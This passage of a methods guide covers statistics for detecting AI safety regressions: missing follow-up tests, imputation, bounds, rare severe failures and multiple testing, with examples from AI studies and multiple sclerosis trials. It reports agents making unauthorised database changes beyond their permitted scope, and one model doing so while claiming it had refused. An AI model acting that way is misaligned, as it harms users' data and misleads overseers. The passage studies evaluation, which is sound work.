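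The same reasoning applies when a model name now points to a new version, so an evaluator should record an exact version identifier with every result if the provider supplies one. The software from Huo and colleagues gives each combination of model, preprocessing and scoring code its own identifier, and won't combine results whose identifiers differ.

The best remedy is to keep the flagged version available. An evaluator can ask the developer to save a copy of that version before patching it, or can collect its answers to a second set of prompts as soon as it is flagged and score them later. Stored answers can still be scored after the model is gone, although the scoring environment may have to be rebuilt.

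In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rebuilding can change results. They regraded 1,929 stored solutions from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Rebuilt software environments changed the majority verdict over three runs in 16 cases, or 0.83%, but did not change which agent was selected as best. In the running example, changes of that size could shift one version's score by at most 0.8 points, and much of the shift would probably cancel if the evaluator scored both versions in the rebuilt environment.

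### Keeping unresolved flags separate

The simplest alternative to guessing is to report unresolved flags as a separate category. This requires no assumption about the missing results, but someone still has to decide what to do while the flags remain unresolved. The category is useful only if its count appears alongside the confirmed regressions. In the patching example, a report of "22 confirmed regressions" would give a very different impression from "22 confirmed and 41 unresolved".

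Huo and colleagues apply the same principle to single tests by never counting inconclusive or incomplete ones as passes. In each test, a model sees two videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and must pick the more plausible one. They run each test under four settings. A test is inconclusive if the model is right under two settings and wrong under two, and incomplete if a run fails. They report accuracy together with the share of tests that reached a verdict.

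One of their results shows why both figures are necessary. After a change to how the harness scored V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, but the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because the number of tests with a verdict fell from 470 to 442. A check that required accuracy not to fall would have accepted the change.

Missing prompts can hide a safety regression in the same way. Suppose the baseline passes 900 of 1,000 prompts in a follow-up and the current version passes 880, but 20 of the current version's 120 failures crash the harness. If the evaluator leaves those 20 out, the current version's pass rate rises to 880 of 980, or 89.8%. The drop shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.2, although only 2% of the current version's results are missing. Long, rambling or malformed answers could plausibly cause both crashes and safety failures,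 so the missing results may well be related to the regression.

A follow-up that stops early for an unrelated reason, such as an exhausted budget, is still a valid test on fewer prompts. With 500 prompts instead of 1,000, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a drop above 2.3 points confirms the flag. Ruling out a 2-point regression requires the current version to score at least 0.3 points better than the baseline, which happens only 41% of the time when nothing has changed. Most results between those limits should leave the flag unresolved. If the evaluator stopped because the early results looked reassuring, it is not safe to interpret the results this way.

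### Using the next available test

Another option is to use the next scheduled test in place of the missing follow-up. This works only if the system is still the same version and any regression has lasted until then.

If 20% of follow-ups go missing by chance, and 20% of the replacement tests do too, only 4% of flags remain unresolved after the next round. Power recovers from 33% to 39%, and the false alarm rate is still just under 0.25%. In the patching example, suppose 20 of the 50 percentage points of missing follow-ups are due to chance and 30 to patches. The next round can replace only the chance losses, so power rises from 20% to 27%. The evaluator should use the next test only when the follow-up is missing, unless the rule allowed a second follow-up from the start.

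Medical studies often use this rule. *Developing Interim Outcome Measures for Multi-Arm Multistage Clinical Trials in Multiple Sclerosis* (Apap Mangion, Wade and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials with visits every six months. It counted a rise in disability as confirmed if the rise was still present at the next available visit at least six months later, and it did not fill in missing data. By this definition, 495 of 1,927 patients (25.7%) had a confirmed progression within 36 months.

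Under such a rule, a progression can never be confirmed if the patient's disability first rises at the last recorded visit. The rule handles a gap in the middle of the record well, but at the end of the record it counts a missing follow-up as not confirmed. An AI model's record also ends when the developer replaces the model. If the developer replaces it because of a suspected regression, before a follow-up test, the rule counts that regression as not confirmed.

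### Filling in results from similar cases

Imputation means replacing a missing result with a value estimated from other data. For example, if follow-up tests confirmed 40% of earlier flags from the same suite, an evaluator might assume they would also have confirmed 40% of the flags that were never retested.

Imputation works for totals if the follow-up tests are missing at random. In the example with 100 real regressions among 1,000 versions, complete testing would confirm 43 flags on average, and imputation gives the same number. But it doesn't identify which of the flags without a follow-up test are real. If the evaluator chose 40% of those flags at random and called them confirmed, the false alarm rate would be 0.6%, more than twice the intended rate, and the power would be 38%.

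When regressions cause follow-up tests to go missing, the total number of confirmed flags is also wrong. In the patching example, follow-up tests confirm 33% of the flags that receive one, but they would have confirmed 51% of the rest. Imputing 33% for the rest gives a total of 36 confirmed flags instead of 43.

Debray, Simoneau and colleagues (2023) found in *Methods for comparative effectiveness based on time to confirmed disability progression* that more careful imputation can do better. They simulated multiple sclerosis patients whose doctors saw them at uneven intervals. Each data set had 10,000 patients in 20 clinics, and every patient received one of two drugs. The researchers generated a disability score for each month, deleted most of the scores according to one of six visit patterns, and tried to recover the result. They tested each pattern with three sizes of drug effect, for a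 total of 18 scenarios, and simulated each scenario 500 times.

Researchers compared several ways of filling in missing scores on a three-month visit schedule. One carries the last score forward, and another uses the score from the nearest visit. Either method can count a single high score as both the initial rise and its confirmation. If a patient's disability score rises at month 6 and there is no visit at month 9, carrying the score forward fills month 9 with the same high value, and the progression appears confirmed. In an AI evaluation, carrying a flagged score forward likewise counts a missing follow-up test as confirmation of the regression.

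Their own method, multilevel multiple imputation, models how scores change over time, using each patient's other visits, the clinic, the drug and characteristics such as age. It fills each gap 20 times with plausible values, calculates the result from each completed data set and combines the results, so the final interval reflects uncertainty about the missing scores.

The next table shows the scenario where the two drugs were equally good and the chance of a visit depended on the unseen disability score. The hazard ratio compares how quickly patients on the two drugs get worse, and 1 means no difference.

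| Method | Average hazard ratio (true value 1.00) | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Last score carried forward | 1.12 | 7% |
| Nearest visit | 1.07 | 39% |
| Multilevel multiple imputation | 1.00 | 96% |

So the simpler methods made one of two equally good drugs look 7% to 12% worse. In the paper's example of how this can happen, two patients get worse at the same time, but one sees the doctor at 7 months and the other at 4.2 months. Moving each visit to the nearest point on the schedule dates the first patient's progression to month 6 and the second's to month 9. An evaluator who tests one model monthly and another quarterly could create a false difference between them in a similar way.

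Even with multilevel imputation, the 95% intervals in one scenario contained the true value only 60% of the time. The simulation probably also favoured this method, since the scores came from a model with much the same structure as the one used to fill the gaps. Debray and colleagues also used real records of 456 patients, who had a median of two visits each, but the true risk of progression was unknown. For patients on one of the drugs, the estimated risk of a confirmed progression within a year was 14% with multilevel imputation and 23% with the nearest visit.

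Few AI evaluators have nearly this much data. Disability also tends to progress gradually, so neighbouring visits are a good guide to a missing one, whereas a new model version can differ abruptly from the last. Imputation seems reasonable for estimating how many of a year's flags were real, but it is a poor basis for judging one version.

### Best-case and worst-case bounds

Bounds require the fewest assumptions. The evaluator calculates the confirmation rate twice, first counting every missing follow-up test as confirming the flag, then counting every one as failing to confirm it. If 100 flags lead to 40 confirmations, 40 failures to confirm and 20 missing tests, complete testing would have confirmed between 40% and 60% of the flags. The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing tests, so bounds are useful only when few tests are missing.

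The error rates calculated above are also bounds. With 20% of follow-ups missing, the rule's power lies between 33% and 45%. When half of the follow-ups for real regressions are missing, it lies between 20% and 52%.

In their paper's other study, Ding and colleagues reached a clear result on the completed tests but a much less clear one after allowing for the missing tests. They used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches to fix software and automated tests decide whether each patch works. Its grader can run without network access, which stops agents from looking up the solution. They wanted to know whether this setting wrongly rejects patches that the official grader accepted. They registered their criteria in advance, including a rejection rate of at least 3%.

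They drew 312 accepted patches, of which 281 met the conditions for a valid comparison.

| Outcome | Patches |
|---|---|
| Valid comparison, still accepted offline | 281 |
| Valid comparison, rejected offline | 0 |
| Baseline run did not reproduce the official acceptance | 11 |
| Control tests incomplete because they exceeded the memory limit | 11 |
| Task not eligible, mostly because its reference solution failed | 9 |

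The valid comparisons alone give a rejection rate of 0%. If the 11 patches that the baseline run did not reproduce count as rejections, the rate is 3.9% after weighting for how the researchers drew the sample. That exceeds the registered threshold of 3%, but the result does not meet the other registered conditions, which were losses on at least five tasks and a lower confidence bound above 1%. The hypothesis was therefore unsupported, but the paper is right that this result gives no assurance that offline grading is safe. Counting all 31 missing patches as rejections would give an unweighted rate of 9.9%.

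Some of the missing cases may have been related to the question. On one excluded task, the reference solution passed every time with its downloads available and failed every time without them. The study's rules excluded the task because offline grading could not work there for any solution. Excluding it is sensible when testing whether offline grading treats alternative solutions unfairly, but it also removes a case in which offline grading clearly failed.

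Offline grading changed the test conditions for only 59 of the 281 patches, all written in the programming language Go, and the bounds are wider still for these. The other 222 were tested under identical conditions, so they could not have revealed a problem. With no rejections among the 59, the true rejection rate could be as high as 4.95% if the patches are independent. Counting the 13 missing Go patches as rejections raises that limit to 27%.

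Ding and colleagues also ran an extension on 63 more tasks. On one of them, the reference solution failed one of its three baseline runs, which the registered rules did not allow. The researchers kept the task, did not repeat the run, and reported the whole extension as inconclusive. That is a severe consequence for one failed run, and a rule for regular use could allow one repeat after a failed control. But the evaluator would have to write this down beforehand, since repeating only inconvenient controls would bias the result.

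### A drug trial that depended on missing confirmations

Ocrelizumab is a drug for multiple sclerosis. In a trial for the primary progressive form, in which disability increases steadily from the start, 488 patients received the drug and 244 a placebo. The main outcome was a rise in disability that was still present at least 12 weeks later. Some patients got worse and then left treatment before anyone could confirm it, and the statistical result depended on how the company counted them.

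The main analysis counted these patients as having a confirmed progression. According to the European Medicines Agency's 2017 *Assessment report* on the drug, the justification was that about 80% of such worsenings are later confirmed in progressive disease, and that ignoring them would introduce substantial bias. The company also planned in advance two other ways to handle the missing visits, and added another after the trial.

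| Treatment of a missing confirmation | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as confirmed (main analysis) | 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.032 |
| Confirmed only if the patient left by choice or because the drug did not work | 0.77 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.049 |
| Confirmed with a probability of 50% | 0.78 | 0.60 to 1.02 | Not given |
| Ignored | 0.82 | 0.63 to 1.07 | 0.148 |

The drug's benefit was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the analysis counted the missing confirmations. The estimated reduction in risk changed much less, from 24% to 18%. EMA judged the analyses consistent because all of them favoured the drug. That is fair for the size of the effect, but its statistical significance depended on the counting rule.

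Patients probably did not miss the follow-up test at random. In the placebo group, 34% of patients left treatment early, compared with 21% in the drug group. The treatment not working was the reason for 11% of placebo patients and 4% of drug patients. Ignoring the unconfirmed worsenings of patients who left would therefore tend to remove more bad outcomes from the placebo group and make the drug look less effective than it was. Counting them all as confirmed errs in the other direction, because by the company's own figure about one in five would not have been confirmed.

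The trial also treated a pending confirmation differently from one that would never come. If a patient had got worse but was still on treatment when data collection ended, the analysis did not count this as a progression. An evaluator should make the same distinction, because a missing follow-up may be reason for suspicion if a sudden patch has made the test impossible, but not if the test is simply due next week.

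Counting missing follow-ups by the reason they are missing, as in the second row of the table, could work for AI systems too. In the patching example, suppose developers patch only versions that really are worse. If the evaluator counts follow-ups lost to a patch as confirmed and all other missing ones as not confirmed, the power is 40% and the false alarm rate is 0.2%, almost as good as with complete data. In practice, developers will also patch some versions after a false flag, and each of those would be a false confirmation. The rule would also give developers a reason to delay patches, so it is safer to classify missing follow-ups as unresolved and use the reason they are missing as evidence.

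A later placebo-controlled trial again favoured ocrelizumab. In that trial, 32.7% of patients on the drug had a confirmed progression at 12 weeks, against 40.4% on placebo (NeurologyLive, *Ocrelizumab Demonstrates Efficacy Over Placebo in Phase 3b ORATORIO-HAND Trial*, 2025). This makes the first trial's conclusion more likely to be correct, though its data alone left room for doubt.

Roche's *Statistical Analysis Plan WA40404* (2025), the plan for the later trial, removed the rule that counted a progression as confirmed when a patient got worse and then left the study early. Another option is a tipping-point analysis, which does not depend on a single counting rule. Analysts make the assumption about missing patients steadily less favourable until the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether the assumption at that point is plausible.

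Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that follow-up tests would have confirmed at least half of 100 flagged drops, but only 80 of the tests were completed. If 44 of those confirmed the drop, the claim holds as long as at least 6 of the 20 missing tests, or 30%, would have done so too. Since 55% of the completed tests confirmed the drop, the claim is fairly safe unless the flags without a completed test were much more likely to be false.

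## Flagging rare and severe failures

Some failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, matter even if they happen once in 1,000 runs. A rise in such rare failures barely changes a suite's overall score, so the evaluator has to count them separately. Suppose the baseline in the running example fails severely in 1 of 1,000 runs and the current version in 5. The four extra failures lower the pass rate by only 0.4 points, far less than the 1.6-point drop needed for a flag.

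### A fivefold rise that a 5% test misses

Even counting severe failures separately does not produce a flag here. Under the coin-toss test described earlier, the p-value is the chance of at least five heads in six tosses, or (6 + 1)/64 = 10.9%. The normal approximation gives 5.1%, less than half the correct figure, so the evaluator should use the exact test for counts this small.

The difference is significant at the 5% level if the current version fails at least 5 times when the baseline has no failures, 7 times when it has one, and 9 times when it has two. If the true failure rates are 0.1% for the baseline and 0.5% for the current version, the test flags the regression only 31% of the time. Fewer than one in ten of these regressions would pass both this test and a follow-up of the same size judged by the same rule. A single test would need about 2,500 runs of each version to reach 80%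 power.

The evaluator can improve the chance of detecting a regression with 1,000 runs by loosening the threshold. When both versions fail 0.1% of the time, the exact 5% test raises a false alarm only about 0.14% of the time, because the failure counts are rarely high enough to reach significance. A nominal threshold of 12.5% would have a false alarm rate of about 3% and a power of 58%. The false alarm rate would be higher for more common failures, so loosening the threshold works only when the baseline's failure rate is known to be low.

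More baseline data also helps. If the evaluator has rerun the baseline in ten rounds and seen 10 failures in 10,000 runs, then 5 failures in 1,000 runs of the current version give a p-value of 0.9%.

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models adapt to a description of the user's state, such as focus or readiness, and found a similar imbalance. When the models also received instructions based on that description, 6 of 72 responses fell below the minimum safety standard, compared with 1 of 72 in another condition. The two-sided p-value was 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The researchers flagged the imbalance for follow-up but did not attribute it to the instructions. That seems right, since the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

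### What zero failures rule out

If a system fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. For an AI system with 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%.

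The usual standard error is misleading when no run fails. It comes out as zero, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, this does not establish that the true failure probability is zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often an unsafe system would produce a clean result. The table shows some of these figures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

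| True failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | No failures in 2,100 | No failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this difficulty to a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini.

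These limits also hold only if the prompts are independent and resemble those the system will receive in use. In the earlier example where paraphrases tripled the variance, the 1,000 prompts would count as about 333 independent prompts, and the upper limit would be about 0.9%.

The evaluator also needs to count failures and runs in the same unit. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 sampled responses were harmful.

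When failures are very rare, a test that provokes them is more useful than a longer test. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave) that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign doesn't succeed, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence, if an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. The campaign's success rates are invented, and an evaluator would have to measure the 90% rate on a model known to have the fault. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, because the tester adapts each prompt to the previous answers.

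### Why a failure that does not come back may still be real

After a severe failure, the natural response is to run the same test again. If the behaviour has probability p per run, the chance that n repeats all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it again with probability c, the evaluator needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives the number of repeats:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a 5% behaviour and a 95% chance of seeing it again, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 repeats.

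| Chance of failure per run | Chance that ten repeats are all clean | Repeats for a 95% chance of another failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Accepting a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, instead of 95%, reduces the number of runs needed by about a quarter. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives about 45 runs for a 90% chance when the failure rate is 5%.

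Suppose the evaluator initially thinks that a failure is equally likely to be a real behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs or a recording error that will not recur. Ten clean repeats lower the probability that it is real from 50% to 37%, while 59 lower it to about 5%. If the behaviour would occur in 0.5% of runs, ten clean repeats lower the probability only to 49%.

The evaluator rarely knows the failure rate, p. After one failure in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for p is 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the number of repeats needed could be anywhere from about 540 to more than 100,000. Repeating the prompt that failed is usually better than repeating the whole suite, because that prompt may fail much more often than average. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times at fixed settings and found some failures in every model.

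Taking a majority vote over the repeats would hide rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* found that a single answer from a Llama model disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts, and that using three answers reduced this to 5%. But a majority vote counts a prompt as safe even if 9 of its 20 answers are harmful. For severe failures, the evaluator should record the number of failures and the number of runs.

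### How often a single run misses damage

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often damage that an AI agent sometimes causes does not appear in a single run. Nine models carried out 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, totaling 2,128 runs. Most models attempted each task 8 or 16 times. After each run, software compared the database with its starting state and counted changes outside the task's permitted scope as damage.

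In one task, the agent had to reopen an incident and then stop, because the next change lacked a required approval. Every model family caused damage on this task at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and about 18 runs would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. One Llama model made an unauthorised change in 12 of 16 runs but reported that it had refused, so an evaluator who read only the final messages would have recorded those runs as safe refusals.

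No model damaged any task on every run. For each pair of model and task with any damage, Khurdi calculated the share of runs without damage, which is the chance that a one-run audit would miss the problem. This miss rate averaged 80% over 13 pairs from the development models and 57.5% over five pairs from three held-out models, which had played no part in designing the tasks. The study's plan, registered before the held-out tests, made the 80% figure the main statistic and required at least eight held-out pairs for confirmation. Because there were only five, Khurdi reports the 57.5% as descriptive only, but recommends it to readers who want the figure least affected by the design of the tasks.

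The plan also required the "pooled" held-out miss rate to exceed 50%, but did not define the weighting. Khurdi's primary reading weights each pair equally, which gives the 57.5%. Weighting pairs by their number of damaging runs gives 49.4%, which is below the threshold. Khurdi reports both figures and attributes the ambiguity to the plan's wording.

Another rule required a rerun of any pair in which more than 20% of runs ended in errors. Three pairs exceeded this limit, with error rates from 31% to 56%. Khurdi reran none of them, though the rule did not strictly apply to one, which belonged to an exploratory test. Only one of the three counted toward the held-out miss rate. Excluding it raises that rate to 62.5%, so including it did not inflate the result.

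The 80% figure probably understates the problem for rare damage. A development pair counted only if at least one of its eight runs caused damage, so its measured miss rate could not exceed 87.5%. Damage that occurs once in 100 runs would usually not have appeared in eight runs.

Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the study does not show how common damage is in ordinary use. The miss rates also apply to single tasks. At the observed rates, running every task once would catch the Mistral model damaging something about 93% of the time, because it had three risky tasks. The chance would be only 12.5% for the DeepSeek model, which had one.

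### Whether one severe failure should block a release

Because severe failures are easy to miss, some developers argue that a single verified failure should stop a release. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes running each test case three to five times and passing it only if every trial succeeds. For safety rules, every case must pass, and a trial that the grader cannot decide counts as a failure. Song argues that a prohibited action in one trial out of five would still be a breach in production. Failures found in production become permanent test cases, though a formal review can retire obsolete ones.

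Song illustrates the rule with an invented example of an agent that moderates product reviews. A new prompt raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three reviews that contain personal data. The new prompt would pass a test of the average, but Song's rule blocks it.

The objection to such a rule is that it fails more systems as the number of trials grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) explains that if each trial succeeds with probability θ, all k trials succeed with probability θᵏ. The table compares two systems, one failing five times as often as the other.

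| Rule | Runs | Passes if 0.1% of runs fail | Passes if 0.5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 100 | 90% | 61% |
| No failures | 598 | 55% | 5% |
| No failures | 2,000 | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| At most 4 failures | 2,000 | 95% | 3% |

The more dangerous system passes 61% of the time with 100 runs, while the safer one passes 14% with 2,000. A developer can therefore improve the odds of passing by testing less. If the suite keeps growing, as Song recommends, even an unchanged system becomes more likely to fail.

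When an agent may retry until a checker accepts its work, allowing more attempts makes acceptance less reliable. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a system allowed one attempt and a system allowed ten can receive certificates that look identical but differ greatly in quality. If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad work, at least one of ten independent bad attempts will pass 65% of the time.

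The rule in the last row of the table avoids most of this problem. A system passes if the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 0.5%, which allows up to four failures in 2,000 runs. Under this rule, more testing makes a safe system more likely to pass. The evaluator has to choose the tolerable rate in advance, like the margin, and that rate should reflect how widely people will use the system. A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 severe failures in a million uses.

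For some failures, no rate is acceptable, and it is then reasonable to block a release after one verified case, depending on the consequences of a delay. But passing such a test is weak evidence of safety when the number of runs is small. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five runs. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, use the same number for every version and report it with the result.

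### Showing that a failure can happen or that it has become more common

One verified failure proves that the current version can fail in that way, even if later runs are clean. When failures are rare, false reports can easily outnumber real failures. If an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and the true failure rate is 0.1%, 1,000 runs will produce about ten false reports and one real failure. A person should therefore check each reported failure against the full record and, for an agent, against what it actually changed.

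A single case is almost no evidence that a failure has become more common. If the baseline had no failures in 1,000 runs and the current version had one in the same number, the one-sided p-value is 50%, because the failure was equally likely to come from either version if the rate hadn't changed. One failure can even be evidence of a low rate. In Kaur's calculations, exactly one failure in 520 prompts is almost seven times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

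Testing the current version more than the baseline can also make an old failure look new. If both versions fail on average once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator has a 63% chance of seeing the failure in 10,000 runs of the current version, but only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs of the baseline.

To find out whether the failure has become more common, the evaluator can run both versions many times on the prompt that failed. For example, if the current version fails 6 of 50 new runs and the baseline fails none, the p-value is about 1.6%. The original failure should not count, because it is the reason the evaluator chose that prompt. The result shows only that the current version is worse on this prompt, and the baseline may be worse on others. To show that severe failures are more common overall, the evaluator has to compare both versions on the whole suite.

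A verified severe failure is not a confirmed regression until that comparison shows a rise. The evaluator should record it separately and can still act on it, because a dangerous behaviour may need fixing even if the baseline had it too.

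## Testing many measures over many rounds

A safety suite usually reports several measures, such as a pass rate for each category of harmful request, and the evaluator tests all of them in every round. A false alarm rate that is acceptable for one test produces frequent false alarms across so many tests.

Suppose the evaluator tracks 20 measures, each with its own 1,000 prompts and a standard error of 1 point, and tests each one at 5%. If nothing has changed, the chance that no measure is flagged is 0.95²⁰ = 36%, so the chance of at least one preliminary flag is 64%. An independent follow-up at 5% cuts each measure's rate of false confirmed flags to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one in the round to 1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 4.9%. Over 12 such rounds, or 240 tests, that chance rises to 45%.

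| On an unchanged system | 20 measures, 1 round | 20 measures, 12 rounds | 20 measures, 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any preliminary flag | 64% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Expected preliminary flags | 1 | 12 | 52 |
| Chance of any false confirmed flag | 4.9% | 45% | 93% |
| Expected false confirmed flags | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The probabilities in the table assume that the measures vary independently. If they tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because they ran on the same slow server, false flags come in clusters. Fewer rounds then contain a false flag, but the expected number of false flags stays the same. With 20 independent measures, four or more false flags would appear in only 1.6% of rounds, so four at once would be good evidence that something had changed. If the measures are correlated, a single accident could easily cause all four.

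### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag in a round below 5%, the evaluator tests each of the 20 measures at 0.25%. This works regardless of how the measures are correlated, but it cuts the power to detect a 2-point regression from 64% to 21%, as the strict single test did earlier.

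Benjamini and Hochberg's milder correction limits the expected share of flags that are false. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 1/20 of 5%, the next with 2/20 of 5%, and so on, and flags every measure up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.7%, only the first passes Bonferroni's limit of 0.25%, but all three pass Benjamini and Hochberg's limits of 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75%. The method helps most when several measures have worsened together, and is hardly more sensitive than Bonferroni's to a single regression.

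With a two-step rule, the evaluator can apply the correction to either the preliminary flag or the follow-up. The table shows the statistical power to confirm a 2-point regression in one of the 20 measures.

| First test, then follow-up | Chance of any false confirmed flag per round | Power, follow-up of 1,000 prompts | Power, follow-up of 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 5% (no correction) | 4.9% | 41% | 63% |
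| 0.25%, then 5% | 0.25% | 13% | 21% |
| 5%, then 0.25% | 0.25% | 13% | 56% |

The correction belongs at the follow-up if that test is larger than the first, because the extra prompts can make up for the stricter threshold. A strict first test would miss most 2-point regressions, so they would never get a follow-up. If both tests are the same size, it makes no difference where the correction goes. An unchanged system will need one follow-up per round on average, so a follow-up of 4,000 prompts adds 20% to the 20,000 prompts of the regular tests.

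The follow-up uses new data, so the evaluator only has to correct for the number of follow-up tests, not for all 20 measures. If only one measure raises a flag, its follow-up uses the ordinary 5% threshold. If two do, each follow-up uses a 2.5% threshold. This keeps the chance of a false confirmation at about 3.2% per round.

Limiting the chance of a false confirmation to 5% over a year of monthly rounds would require testing follow-ups at a significance level of about 0.4%. The power would then be 17% with 1,000-prompt follow-ups and 58% with 4,000. Such a strict limit is often unnecessary. Without any correction, the evaluator should expect 0.6 false confirmations a year, or one about every 20 months. If investigating one takes a few days of work, accepting them is probably better than missing more real regressions. The evaluator should then report the expected number next to the confirmed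 flags, counting every measure tested, not just those that raised a flag.

### One overall score or separate measures

Combining all the measures into one score avoids the correction, because there is only one test. It also reduces the noise, since the 20 measures together have 20,000 prompts and a standard error of 0.22 points. But a regression in one measure shrinks to a twentieth of its size in the overall score.

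| Rule, each with a false alarm rate of about 5% per round | Power if every measure drops by 0.5 points | Power if one measure drops by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled test at 5% | 72% | 23% |
| Separate tests at 0.25% each | 19% | 88% |
| Pooled test at 2.5% and separate tests at 0.125% each | At least 61% | At least 84% |

The last row splits the allowed false alarms equally between the two approaches. This loses little power in either case, so it is a sensible default when the evaluator doesn't know what form a regression will take.

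Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine several benchmarks into one p-value:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and applies the McNemar test to the totals. Large benchmarks therefore count for more.
- The max drop test divides each benchmark's drop by its standard error and takes the largest result. A computer then replaces every flip with a fair coin toss, many times over, and counts how often the largest of the simulated drops is at least as extreme. This corrects for having picked the worst benchmark.
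- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a known distribution (chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom per benchmark).

They compared pooling, the max drop test and Fisher's method in simulations with 1 to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 items each, a flip rate of 10% and 1,000 repetitions per setting. When nothing had changed, each test raised a false alarm in about 5% of cases or fewer. Pooling detected a drop most often when every benchmark became slightly worse, with 52% of flips going from pass to fail (a drop of 0.4 points). The max drop test detected a drop most often when only one benchmark became worse, with 58% of its flips going from pass to fail (a drop of 1.6 points). Fisher's method ranked second in both scenarios.

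The researchers flag a model when any of the three p-values is below 5%. By Bonferroni's argument, this rule has a false alarm rate of at most 15%. The rate was usually lower in the simulations because the three tests share the same data. This seems acceptable for a preliminary flag but too high for a confirmation.

The choice of test made a large difference for the Llama model with 8-bit weights. Its pooled p-value was 21%, but the max drop test, which accounts for the choice among six benchmarks, gave 1.4%. The largest drop was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the model newly failed 17 items and newly passed 4, giving a p-value of 0.36% for that benchmark alone. The pooled test did not detect this drop, partly because the model gained a net 25 items on MMLU-Pro, which supplies nearly half of all the questions. The GPQA result still needs a follow-up, because if none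 of the study's 13 compressed variants had become worse, at least one would have a p-value of 1.4% or lower about 17% of the time.

The max drop test and Fisher's method give different answers if the evaluator splits or merges benchmarks, but the pooled test does not. An evaluator who uses either of the first two should therefore decide how to group the benchmarks before seeing the results.

Large changes on individual dimensions can be hard to see in an overall safety score. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall rate of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise, even though the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and 16 on acceptance of oversight. If all seven dimensions had equal weight, those two drops would lower the overall score by about 5 points, roughly the margin of error. They would therefore have been hard to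 detect in the overall score even if the other five dimensions had not changed.

Counting how many measures fell is a poor substitute for either kind of test. GPT-5.5 scored below its predecessor in six of nine categories, but if every category were equally likely to rise or fall, six or more would fall 25% of the time.

### Adding up the evidence with a cumulative sum chart

The confirmation rules compared earlier start over in every round, so they miss a series of drops that each stay just below the threshold. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence forward from one round to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends CUSUM and related methods for monitoring deployed models.

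The evaluator keeps a running total S and updates it after each round:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + d − k)

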